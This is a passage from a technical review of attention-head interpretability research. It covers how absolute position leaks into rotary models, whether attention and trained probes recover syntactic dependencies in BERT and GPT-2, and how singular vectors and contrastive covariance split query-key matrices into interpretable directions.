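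Attention in rotary models varies with absolute position, even though position enters the rotary formula only as the distance between two tokens. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) proposes two sources of this variation.

One is the causal mask. Even if every score depends only on distance, so that $s_{ij} = f(i-j)$, with the usual scaling included in $f$, the attention weight is

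$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{\sum_{n=0}^{i} e^{f(n)}},$$

and the sum has more terms at later positions. If all scores are equal, a token at position 1, counting from zero, gives each available token half of its attention, while a token at position 99 gives each 1%.

The other source of position information is the residual stream. The token at position 0 can attend only to itself, so its vector in every layer depends on that token alone. Inputs to Llama and Mistral always begin with the same start token, which gives all later positions a fixed reference point. Later layers can use it to build up information about position, which then enters their queries and keys.

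Ruscio and colleagues measured the leakage as the extra share of variance in the scores explained by adding the two absolute positions to a prediction based only on distance, with a separately fitted value for each distance. The leakage averaged between 1% and 2% in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, but most of it came from the start of the text. In Llama it was 30% for the first five querying positions and 0.3% beyond position 200. In the first four layers of the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, leakage was steady for texts of up to about 80 tokens and then fell roughly with the square root of the length.

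They then removed the causal mask from the trained models, and the average leakage dropped to 35% of its original value in Llama, 12% in Mistral and 9% in Qwen. They attribute the remaining leakage to the residual stream. Replacing the opening marker's embedding in Llama removed 40% of this remaining leakage at the first five positions, but replacing the vector at position 0 in every layer increased it by 28%. They attribute the increase to the replacement varying from prompt to prompt.

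Both mechanisms follow from how attention works, but the division between them is doubtful. The mask acts in the softmax, after the scores are computed, while the regression is supposed to fit the scores themselves. In the first layer the scores come straight from token embeddings, so removing the mask can't change them, and all the leakage there should survive. Ruscio and colleagues report that only about half of it does in Mistral's layer 0. Their figures for Llama are also inconsistent, because the surviving share can't be 35% overall if it is between 50% and 70% in every layer.

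Leakage of absolute position changes little about what the first layer's weights show. The score for a pair of tokens at a given distance is the same anywhere in the text, and only the softmax normalization differs. Any apparent leakage in first-layer scores must reflect where particular tokens tend to appear. For example, the start marker always comes first. From the second layer on, the weights alone no longer determine the position signal.

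### Averaging out position in later layers

Since later layers have no table of position vectors, researchers estimate the position signal by running the model on many texts. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the residual stream in each layer into four parts. For position $t$ in text $c$,

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t} .$$

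Here $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions. The position part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ over all texts, minus $\mu$, and the context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over all positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The remainder is whatever these averages don't capture.

In GPT-2 the position parts trace a smooth curve, often a spiral, in about 11 dimensions, and they are almost orthogonal to the context parts, which cluster by topic. An attention score then splits into four terms, much as it does in the first layer: position with position, content with content, and two mixed terms. Content here means the context part plus the remainder. In the examples that Song and Zhong show, the position term explains attention to neighbouring tokens, while the content term explains attention to identical tokens and the attention of induction heads.

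The method recovers only the positional information that is the same in every text. Information such as "third word of the sentence" goes into the remainder, because sentences start at different places in different texts. Song and Zhong acknowledge that they hardly study the remainder, which also contains most information about individual tokens. They also leave out the first token and the final layer, where the pattern does not hold.

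The split is less useful for rotary models. On web text, the size of the position part relative to the whole averages 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2. Llama 2's figure is above zero, so some position information does enter its residual stream. But the rotation comes after the split, so the position term misses the main way distance affects the score.

Researchers can estimate Gibson's positional kernels, which describe attention by position alone, for later layers in a similar way. The method averages a head's keys instead of the residual stream:

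1. Run the model on about 500 texts and average the head's keys at each position.
2. Take the dot product of one query with each average key.
3. Apply softmax to the results, leaving out the first few positions.

Averaging the keys accounts for normalization, because the model has already applied it. Any content that is equally common at all positions adds the same amount to every average, and softmax cancels it. The quantity $1/\sum_j \pi_j^2$ measures the width of a kernel $\pi$, and equals $n$ when attention is spread evenly over $n$ tokens. By this measure, the third and fourth layers of GPT-2 small have many heads that attend only to the nearest tokens, while three known induction heads in layer 5 have nearly uniform kernels, as expected for heads that search for a match anywhere in the text.

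The estimate fails when the average content changes with position. The first token is the clearest case, because many later heads use it as an attention sink, so the method leaves out the first positions. A head that tracks sentences would make the estimate unreliable throughout the text. In a rotary model, the kernel also depends on the key's content, since the rotation acts on the whole key, so a single curve describes a head only if its keys are nearly alike. The fixed-distance heads with nearly constant keys meet that condition, but a head that distinguishes between tokens may not.

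## Grammatical relations and what trained probes recover

A verb and its subject don't have to resemble each other, and they can be adjacent or ten words apart, so listing the keys that score highest for a head is a poor way to look for grammatical relations. Researchers have mostly used parsed sentences instead, checking whether a head's attention, or a classifier trained on the model's vectors, recovers the parse.

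The parse is usually a dependency tree, which attaches every word except one to another word in the sentence. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns attach to "chase", one as its subject and one as its object. Linguists call "chase" the head of both nouns, but "parent" avoids confusion with attention heads. The usual measure is the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words that a method attaches to the right parent. An undirected version, UUAS, counts a link as correct even if the method swaps parent and child.

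### Probing pairs of words

A classifier that receives a single key vector can learn whether the token is a noun, or whether it is plural. It can't tell which verb the noun belongs to, since that depends on a second word. The simplest probe for a relation takes both vectors and fits a matrix $B$ to labelled examples:

$$b_{ij} = x_i^\top B\, x_j .$$

The head's own score, $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, has the same form. The difference is that researchers fit $B$ to grammatical labels, while $W_{QK}$ comes from training the model on text. One can also fit the probe to the head's own queries and keys:

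$$b_{ij} = q_i^\top B\, k_j, \qquad s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j .$$

The head's comparison is then the special case in which $B$ is the identity matrix.

The two can give opposite answers. Suppose that in a model that reads in both directions, such as BERT, a head gives "chase" the query $(1,0)$, "dogs" the key $(0,1)$ and "cats" the key $(1,0)$. A probe trained to find subjects could settle on

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

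| Key | Head's score from "chase" | Probe's score from "chase" |
|---|---|---|
| "dogs" (subject) | 0 | 1 |
| "cats" (object) | 1 | 0 |

The probe identifies the subject from the head's query and key vectors alone, while the head itself scores the object higher. A successful bilinear probe therefore shows that the relation could be computed from the two vectors. Determining which relation the head computes requires examining its own scores.

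### What word order alone can explain

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) used attention weights directly, without training a probe. They ran BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on parsed *Wall Street Journal* articles. For each word, they treated the word it attended to most as the head's prediction, and they looked for the head that predicted each grammatical relation best.

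Many relations are easy to guess from word order. An English determiner usually comes just before its noun, so a rule that always picks the next word finds the right noun about half the time. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a positional baseline, which always guesses the word at the most common distance for the relation being tested. In the table, 8-11 means head 11 of layer 8.

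| Relation | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Positional baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Object of a preposition | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Verb particle | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| All relations | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The highest accuracy is 99.1%, for particles such as "up" in "give up", but this is among the less informative results because guessing the previous word already gets 91.4%. The head for direct objects is much better evidence of grammar because it beats its baseline by 47 points.

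The baseline matters most in early layers, where many heads attend by position. Clark and colleagues found nine heads in BERT that put more than half of their attention on the previous or the next token, and six of them are in the first four layers. A head that always attended to the next word would score about 70% on nouns that modify nouns and 68% on adjectives, so without the baseline it would seem to specialize in noun phrases.

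However, a head could beat the baseline without following grammar, because the baseline allows only one distance per relation. A head that favours nearby tokens and also favours nouns could do better than any fixed distance, and GPT-2's first layer has separate score terms for both preferences.

### Specialist heads, but no parser

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the test on larger models, BERT-large and RoBERTa, which have 24 layers of 16 heads. They also ran a BERT with random weights. For each relation they report the best of the 384 heads, ignoring direction:

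| Relation | BERT-large (%) | Positional baseline (%) | Random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Determiner | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Subject | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adjective | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverb | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

Picking the best of 384 heads will inflate the result somewhat, but it can't explain the large gaps, because the random model's best head was also picked from 384. The small margins for adjectives and adverbs are less reliable.

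Htut and colleagues then tested whether any single head encodes a full parse. For each head, they treated the attention weights as the strengths of links between words and found the tree with the greatest total strength, starting from the true root. The best trees were only slightly better than a right-branching tree, a standard trivial baseline for English, even though the baseline wasn't given the root. BERT thus has heads that specialize in single relations, but apparently none that parses whole sentences.

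Clark and colleagues tried combining the heads instead. Their attention-only probe learns two weights for each head $k$, one for each direction of attention, and estimates the probability that word $i$ is the parent of word $j$:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k} w_k\, a^{k}_{ij} + u_k\, a^{k}_{ji}\Big).$$

The probe learns only 288 weights, two for each of the 144 heads. In a second version, the weights also depend on the two words, which are represented by GloVe vectors (word embeddings that ignore context). This probe can, for example, give more weight to head 8-11 when the child is "the".

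| Method | UAS (%) |
|---|---|
| Right-branching tree | 26 |
| GloVe vectors and distance, no attention | 58 |
| Attention only | 61 |
| Attention and GloVe vectors | 77 |
| Same, with attention from a mostly random BERT | 30 |

Clark and colleagues conclude that BERT's attention maps capture a good deal of English syntax. The probe's 77% score supports this, since the same probe scores only 30% when most of BERT's weights are random. But the 61% for attention alone is less impressive than the comparison with the right-branching tree suggests, because a small network given only two words and the distance between them reaches 58% without BERT.

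### Retraining keys, queries and values

If a trained model's attention follows grammar only in part, its keys and queries might learn to follow it better. Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues tested this on multilingual BERT in 18 languages in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* (2021). They attached a parser to the model's output and trained the two together on parsed sentences, updating only some of the model's weights each time. The parser passes the output through a few small layers, then scores pairs of words with a bilinear function. After training, they ignored the parser and extracted trees from single heads, much as Htut and colleagues had done.

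| Weights updated | Best head, English (UUAS, %) | Best head, average of 18 languages |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47 | 49 |
| Keys only | 53 | 55 |
| Queries only | 66 | 63 |
| Keys and queries | 65 | 63 |
| Values only | 64 | 64 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 60 | 60 |
| Everything | 71 | 66 |

Linking every word to its neighbour would score 36% in English and 43% on average.

Ravishankar and colleagues conclude that keys and queries contributed surprisingly little, and that value vectors align best with syntax. This is true of the average over all heads, which barely rose when they updated only keys or queries. For the best head, though, queries did about as well as values, and in English slightly better. Updating the queries sharpened a few heads and left most alone, which is what one would expect if parsing needs only a few good heads. (Their paper describes keys as belonging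 to the token that attends, the reverse of the usual convention, so the gap between keys and queries needs some caution.)

A layer's values don't affect its own attention scores, but they change the residual stream from which later layers compute their queries and keys. In most languages, the best head after tuning the values was in the last layer, where the most changes have accumulated. The experiment therefore can't show that values matter more than the query-key comparison, because tuning the values improves the scores only through that comparison.

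The trees also come from the same sentences that Ravishankar and colleagues used for tuning, so memorization could explain part of every gain.

The parser's accuracy on other sentences illustrates the difference between a trained comparison and the one an attention head makes. Accuracy was about the same whichever weights the researchers updated, and even when they froze the whole model. The original vectors already held enough information for a trained bilinear parser, although no head's attention came close to displaying a full tree.

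### Grammar by depth

*Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020), a survey of this work, reports that the layers that reflect grammar best are mostly in the middle. It places BERT's syntactic heads in layers 4 to 8, counting from 1, although Clark and colleagues' table also includes a good one in layer 9. Attention in GPT-2 aligns with dependency links best in the fourth and fifth layers. In translation models with six encoder layers, Voita and others found heads that beat the positional baseline by more than 10% in every layer but the first. Ravishankar and colleagues saw no improvement from tuning below layer 7.

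According to the survey, lower layers of GPT-2 align more with determiners, auxiliaries and conjunctions, and upper layers more with subjects. Determiners and auxiliaries come from a short list of words and are usually close to their parents, so an attention head can find many of these links from word identity and position.

The first layer can't do much more than that. In "I think that the dog sleeps" and "The man with the dog sleeps", "dog" and "sleeps" occupy the same positions if each word is one token, but "dog" is the subject only in the first sentence. In GPT-2's first layer, the query-key score from "sleeps" to "dog" is therefore the same in both sentences, even if the attention weights differ. A trained pair probe on first-layer vectors would also give the same result for both, so it would get one of them wrong.

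A probe on the first layer could still score well on average. Clark and colleagues' baseline, a small network with roughly the same information as a first-layer head (two words and the distance between them), attaches 58% of words correctly. A similar score from a first-layer probe would not be evidence that the layer had computed any sentence structure.

Probes trained on the residual stream give a similar picture of depth, though with a gentler slope. The most common one, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, learns a matrix $B$ such that

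$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2$$

approximates the number of links between two words in the tree, where $h$ is a word's vector in some layer. Multiplied out, this contains the bilinear term $-2\,h_i^\top B^\top B\, h_j$. The matrix $B^\top B$ is symmetric, so the probe can't tell parent from child, whereas a QK matrix can. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained this probe and two others on 32 models. Accuracy typically peaked in the middle layers, and for most models within the first half of the network, but it did not predict how well a model handled grammar in practice.

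Limisiewicz and Mareček note that trained probes do better in the first and last layers than methods that extract trees from attention. This is not surprising, because a probe can combine pieces of information that no attention head compares.

Distance affects these probes too. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) fitted them throughout five models, including GPT-2, from the raw embeddings onward. In all five, the share of links recovered fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. Passive auxiliaries ("was" in "was eaten") were among the easiest relations to recover, and adverbial clauses, though about as common, were among the hardest. Probes did worse on relations whose parents were a varied set of words. Vigneaux and colleagues conjecture that attention heads have trouble with such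 relations because they have to point in many different directions.

### When syntactic attention appears in training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT from scratch three times and tracked how well its best attention heads matched dependency links. The match improved abruptly at the start of a steep fall in prediction error. Soon afterward, accuracy also jumped on BLiMP, a test of how often the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair.

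To see whether the first change was necessary for the second, they added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma_{ij} ,$$

where the sum runs over grammatically linked words and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the largest attention weight between them. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. After 100,000 steps the results were as follows.

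| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |

Suppression hurt performance on grammar, but the model still scored well above the 0.50 expected from random guessing, so it must have handled many of the sentences in other ways. Promotion didn't help grammar and made prediction much worse. Brief early suppression slightly improved prediction, perhaps because the model could learn something else first, but the advantage faded with longer training.

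Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability to develop. The timing and suppression results both support a causal role, which is evidence most probing studies can't provide. But grammatically linked words are often neighbours, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general. Penalizing attention between unrelated words at the same distances would show how much of the damage comes from losing attention to grammatical links. The measure also draws on heads from every layer, so the result doesn't isolate the role of early layers.

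In a trained model, the grammatical heads matter less than their attention patterns suggest. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads of GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. The heads are in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6, so two of them count as early. They tested the model on 48 unfinished sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", which can continue with "blooming" if the flower is the subject or "made" if the bed is. They scored the model on a scale where 1 means that it treats the correct noun as the subject and 0 means that it treats the wrong one as the subject. When they forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, the average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72.

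The model therefore still favoured the true subject. In 12% of resampled comparisons, redirecting four random heads had a larger effect than redirecting these four, so the difference wasn't significant. On a second measure, which used all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, just below the usual threshold for significance. The heads probably have some influence, but the model can evidently get the subject from elsewhere. Timkey and Linzen suggest the heads may be left over from an earlier stage of training.

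### Recent probes of queries and keys

Most work so far probes attention weights or the residual stream. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 look at the queries and keys themselves, though mostly for properties other than grammar.

*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) trains linear probes on a model that compresses each token's vector from 512 numbers to 128 before producing keys and values. At every layer tested, including layer 0, the compressed vector kept 99% to 100% of the probe's accuracy on entities. For parts of speech, accuracy was 0.891, compared with 0.975 for the full vector. Information about position was mostly lost. A probe that sorted positions into 16 ranges was right 13% to 22% of the time, which the paper calls near chance, although random guessing among equal ranges would give about 6%. These are all properties of single tokens, so the results limit what a key could contribute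 but don't show what any query matches.

It is also hard to credit such a property to one head. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear combination of a few other heads' vectors can often reconstruct a head's queries and keys, in models including Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B. If a linear probe can read a property from one head's keys, it can probably read it from several other heads' keys too. Before calling a head specialised, researchers should therefore run the same probe on neighbouring heads.

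The method of Lee and colleagues deals with pairs. It takes a property that a query and a key may or may not share, holds the other properties fixed, and compares the average products of the two vectors:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q k^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\big].$$

This method needs labels, as a trained probe does, but it has no free matrix $B$ that could learn a comparison the head doesn't make. The diagonal entries of $q k^\top$ add up to $q \cdot k$, so those of $\Delta C$ add up to the average amount by which a match raises the head's actual score. In the toy example, where the head prefers the object, the sum for "is the subject of" would be negative, making the trained probe's error obvious.

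*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) also changes the keys. It studies heads that pick out the items in a list that fit a request, such as the item in a given category. The researchers copied in a query from a different request and swapped the keys of two items. In 432 of 552 examples, the head attended to the item that now had the matching key. This is good evidence that the query carries the property sought and the key carries the item's properties, but the relation is semantic rather than grammatical.

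No one seems to have published a probe that predicts grammatical relations between pairs of words from the queries and keys of GPT-2's first layer. Anyone who trains one should compare it with a probe given only the two words and their positions.

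## Pairs of directions on which queries and keys match

A trained probe can learn a comparison that the attention head never makes. Researchers can avoid this problem by splitting the head's own score into parts simple enough to interpret. Each part pairs a query direction with a key direction, and it adds much to the score only if the querying token has a large component along the first and the key token has a large component along the second. In a head that matches verbs with their subjects, for example, researchers might hope to find a "verb" direction paired with a "noun" direction.

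A QK matrix can be split into pairs of directions in infinitely many ways, so the difficulty is finding a split whose directions are interpretable. Researchers have tried three approaches.

| Method | Where the directions come from | What it needs besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors | the QK matrix itself | text, to see which pairs the head uses |
| Contrastive covariance | average products of queries and keys | text with labelled matches and mismatches |
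| Learned features | a dictionary trained on internal vectors | a great deal of text, and a description of each feature |

### Splitting a QK matrix into singular vectors

The singular value decomposition writes the QK matrix of a GPT-2 head as a sum of 64 pieces:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

Here $u_k$ is a query-side direction, $v_k$ is its paired key-side direction, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ is the pair's strength. The toy QK matrix whose only nonzero entry is 2 has a single pair, with $u = (1,0)$, $v = (0,1)$ and $\sigma = 2$. Two negative components multiply to a positive number, so one pair can match two kinds of token, one at the positive end of its directions and one at the negative end.

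The decomposition requires all the $u_k$ to be at right angles to one another, and likewise all the $v_k$. Features needn't obey this rule. Suppose a head matches the query feature $(1,0)$ with the key feature $(1,0)$, and the query feature $(0.6, 0.8)$ with the key feature $(0,1)$, both with strength 1. Its QK matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its strongest singular pair is $u \approx (0.89, 0.45)$ and $v \approx (0.71, 0.71)$. Both directions lie exactly halfway between the two features on their side, so anyone who tried to interpret them would see a blend. Singular vectors can recover several features only if those features are close to orthogonal.

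Even a dominant singular pair may not encode a relation between tokens. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) analyses small one-layer transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. In one of them, the table of token-to-token scores has a first singular value of about 7,440 and a second of about 15, so the first pair accounts for nearly all of the table. Its key-side direction tracks the size of the number, but the scores hardly vary with the querying token, so the head attends more to large numbers whatever the query. In the earlier notation, the pair encodes the standing preference $c(b)$, not the relation $m(a,b)$.

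### Why singular vectors might line up with features

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) studies the question in a toy model whose features are directly observable.

1. Each input switches on a random set of features, each with a random strength.
2. The model adds up the corresponding feature directions, weighted by strength, to form a token vector.
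3. One part of the model tries to recover the strengths from the token vector. Overlapping features make this harder, so training pushes them apart.
4. An attention head compares pairs of token vectors and learns to reproduce a target attention pattern. The researchers decide which pairs of features raise the target score.

Training adjusts the feature directions and the head's matrices together. With 20 features in 10 dimensions and no attention head, the features formed ten opposite pairs, one per dimension. The researchers then added a head that had to attend whenever one chosen feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. The trained QK matrix had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two chosen features. In a larger version, with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to match, all 40 features in those pairs lined up with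 singular vectors.

If $x_1$ is the query feature and $y_1$ is the key feature, then $W_{QK}\,y_1$ must have a large dot product with $x_1$ and small ones with all other query features. Training therefore turns $W_{QK}\,y_1$ towards $x_1$ and, by the same argument, turns $W_{QK}^\top x_1$ towards $y_1$. Two directions that a matrix and its transpose map onto each other are a singular pair.

Theorem 1 makes this precise. Informally, if the target score is high only when $x_1$ is in the query token and $y_1$ is in the key token, the trained QK matrix has exactly one singular pair,

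$$u \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad v \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1, \qquad \text{where } \Sigma_X = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

and $\Sigma_Y$ is the same sum for the key features. The matrix $\Sigma_X$ records how crowded with features each direction is, and its inverse tilts the singular vector away from the crowded ones, which would otherwise cause false matches. Take the query features $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ again. For the first, the formula gives $(1, -0.75)$, whose dot product is 1 with the first feature and 0 with the second. This is a perfect detector for the first feature, but its cosine similarity to that feature is only 0.8. If the features are evenly spread over all directions, $\Sigma_X$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the tilt disappears, and the singular vectors are the features themselves.

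Adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so a head that reproduces the target attention weights must also reproduce all the differences between target scores. Since tokens vary in every direction, only one QK matrix can do that. However, the proof assumes that the target weights come from a QK matrix that already has the form above. It shows that training would recover this matrix, which is less than the informal statement suggests. With more features than dimensions, a QK matrix generally can't respond to one pair of features without responding to others, and the formula is only the best linear approximation. The theorem doesn't cover a head trained on the actual presence of features, but in the simulations such a head learns the same matrix.

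A second theorem allows features to be spread slightly unevenly. It requires a measure of unevenness, which is 0 for a perfectly even spread, to stay below 0.5. Franco and colleagues estimated this measure for GPT-2 small using features from sparse autoencoders. These are networks that learn to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. The estimates ranged from 10 to 55 depending on the layer, so the theorem doesn't apply to GPT-2 small.

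They therefore returned to the toy model, froze its features, stretched them by similar amounts along one random direction, and trained only the head. The average cosine between a feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75. This is encouraging but less impressive than it sounds, because even a random direction in ten dimensions has a cosine of about 0.6 with the closest of ten orthogonal directions.

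The toy features can also move more freely than token embeddings. During training, the singular vectors aligned with the most important feature first, by about step 1,500. The query-side singular vector for the second pair kept moving until about step 4,000, and then its feature abruptly became orthogonal to the first. Training can't easily adjust an embedding in GPT-2 small to suit one head, because twelve first-layer heads take it as input and the model also uses it to predict tokens. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one head.

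A head may also have more features to match than it has dimensions. In a toy head of dimension 5 with up to 10 pairs to match, the pairs with the highest target scores each kept their own singular vector, while the rest shared the weakest one. The head could confuse the features that shared it. The duplicate-token heads in GPT-2's first layer are an extreme case, because they have to match 50,257 tokens with themselves using at most 64 pairs of directions. Singular vectors are therefore unlikely to give a tidy list of features for heads 1 and 5, even if they work well elsewhere.

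### Testing the prediction in Pythia and GPT-2

In a real model nobody knows the features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If singular vectors match features, and a head attends to a token because of only a few features, then a few singular pairs should account for most of the score. Since attention depends on differences between scores, they worked with relative attention, which is a key's score minus the average score of the other $m-1$ keys:

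$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{l \ne j} s_{il} .$$

Relative attention splits into one term per singular pair, just as the score does. The main test covered 12 heads in Pythia-160M, a small rotary model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Earlier work had placed these heads in the model's circuit for indirect object identification. At the end of training, 1 to 4 singular vectors were typically enough to rebuild a head's relative attention. A small number was also enough for most of the heads tested in GPT-2 small, over 128 prompts.

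This count makes attention look simpler than it may be. It is the smallest number of contributions whose sum reaches the total, and contributions can be negative. If four pairs contribute 6, 5, −5 and −4, the total is 2 and the first pair alone exceeds it, although all four affect the result. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing the sizes of the contributions $c_k$:

$$S = \frac{\big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_k |c_k|\big)^2}{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_k c_k^2} .$$

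$S$ equals 1 when all $n$ contributions have the same size and $1/n$ when only one of them is nonzero. In Pythia, $S$ fell during training. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, $S$ no longer fell.

The rotation test is the study's best evidence because it rules out the explanation that a few very large singular values make any low-rank matrix look simple. Alignment with individual features is still only one possible reason for the result. The researchers note that some singular vectors may instead follow directions that many features share.

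The largest contributions often came from the smallest singular values. This can happen because each contribution is the product of $\sigma_k$ and the tokens' components along $u_k$ and $v_k$, so large components can make up for a small $\sigma_k$. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports a consistent result, using a measure of how much the directions one head writes overlap with those a later head reads. The measure ignores singular values. In a two-layer model, it linked the top induction head to both main previous-token heads, while an older measure that gives more weight to large singular values linked that head to only one. Listing the few pairs with the largest singular values, the natural way to read a head's weights, may therefore leave out the pairs the head uses most.

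### What the singular vectors stand for

A small set of active directions is useful only if we can tell what they mean. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the information that makes a head attend to a particular token:

1. Split the vectors of the two tokens into the outputs of the embedding, the earlier heads and the earlier feed-forward blocks.
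2. Project every output onto every singular vector of the head.
3. Estimate how much each projection adds to the attention weight, taking the competing keys into account.
4. Remove the most important projections one at a time until the attention weight drops below a threshold.

Most of the signals found in this way used a single singular vector. A language model then wrote a short description of each signal from the passages where the signal was strongest, and a language model also judged whether the description fitted those passages better than random ones. The description reliably fitted better for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This test is easy to pass, because even a vague description can fit the chosen passages better than random ones. All the signals also came from prompts for the same name task.

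The method also handles rotary encoding, by moving the rotation from the QK matrix into the token vectors. Each head then has the same singular vectors at every distance. But a token's vector now depends on its position, so a singular vector still doesn't correspond to a fixed list of tokens.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, in *Beyond Components* (2025), select singular pairs by training instead. They learn a weight for each pair, called a mask, to keep the model's output on a task close to the original while using as few pairs as possible. Pairs that the mask leaves out are removed from the QK matrix, which directly tests whether the task needs them. A removed pair may still be essential for another task.

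There is little evidence of any of this in the first layer. The earliest head in the Pythia test is a previous-token head in layer 2. In GPT-2's layer 0, Molina could interpret a few of the QK singular pairs but found no pattern in the singular vectors of the matrices that control what those heads copy. A good test would be to split head 7's score for " sap" at "iens" into singular pairs, then check whether a few pairs account for the score and whether the same pairs also match " Albert" with " Einstein".

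### Comparing matched and mismatched pairs

Singular vectors come from the weights, and researchers have to work out afterwards what they mean. Contrastive covariance, the matched-minus-mismatched average $\Delta C$ of Lee and colleagues, starts from a property that researchers have chosen, and it can also recover the directions on which a head compares it. Suppose each token has a colour and a shape, and the head should attend to the token whose colour and shape match the query's. Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the query's colour and shape, each a list of numbers that average zero, and $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ for the key's. If the token vectors are linear in these properties, then, leaving out noise,

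$$q = W_Q(B_1 z_1 + B_2 z_2), \qquad k = W_K(A_1 z_1' + A_2 z_2').$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how key and query tokens represent each property. Multiplying out the average product gives four terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[q k^\top] = W_Q\Big(B_1 \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1'^\top] A_1^\top + B_1 \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_2'^\top] A_2^\top + B_2 \mathbb{E}[z_2 z_1'^\top] A_1^\top + B_2 \mathbb{E}[z_2 z_2'^\top] A_2^\top\Big) W_K^\top .$$

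Now calculate this average twice, once for keys whose colour matches the query's and once for keys whose colour differs, giving both keys the same shape. The two middle terms are zero because colour and shape are independent. The last term involves only shape, so it is equal in both averages and cancels when we subtract one from the other:

$$\Delta C = W_Q B_1 \Big(\mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1'^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1'^\top \mid \text{no match}]\Big) A_1^\top W_K^\top .$$

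$\Delta C$ contains only the comparison of colours, so its singular value decomposition gives the directions in the head's query and key spaces that carry colour. To decide how many directions there are, Lee and colleagues count the largest singular values until their squares make up 99% of the total. If colour consists of three independent numbers, the count should be three.

To check that the head uses these directions, they swap the colour of two keys and leave the rest alone. With the key-side directions as the columns of $V$, the key $k_a$ becomes

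$$k_a + V V^\top (k_b - k_a),$$

and $k_b$ changes in the opposite way. If the head was attending to token $a$ because of its colour, attention should move to token $b$.

In a toy version of the task with 16 tokens to choose from, the method recovered the right number of dimensions for both properties, as long as the two together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. Swapping both properties moved all the attention to the other token, whereas swapping random directions usually moved much less. When one property was three numbers, each 1 or −1, the queries and keys formed the corners of a cube along the directions the method found.

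The method fails when the properties need more dimensions than the head has. The head then represents them in overlapping directions, so part of the query's colour also interacts with the key's shape. The subtraction still isolates the effect of matching colours, but the directions it returns also contain some shape information, and the count is wrong. A trained head can still work with this overlap because the right token only has to have the highest score before the softmax. Lee and colleagues don't know how often the overlap occurs in real models.

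### Categories and boxes in Llama and Qwen

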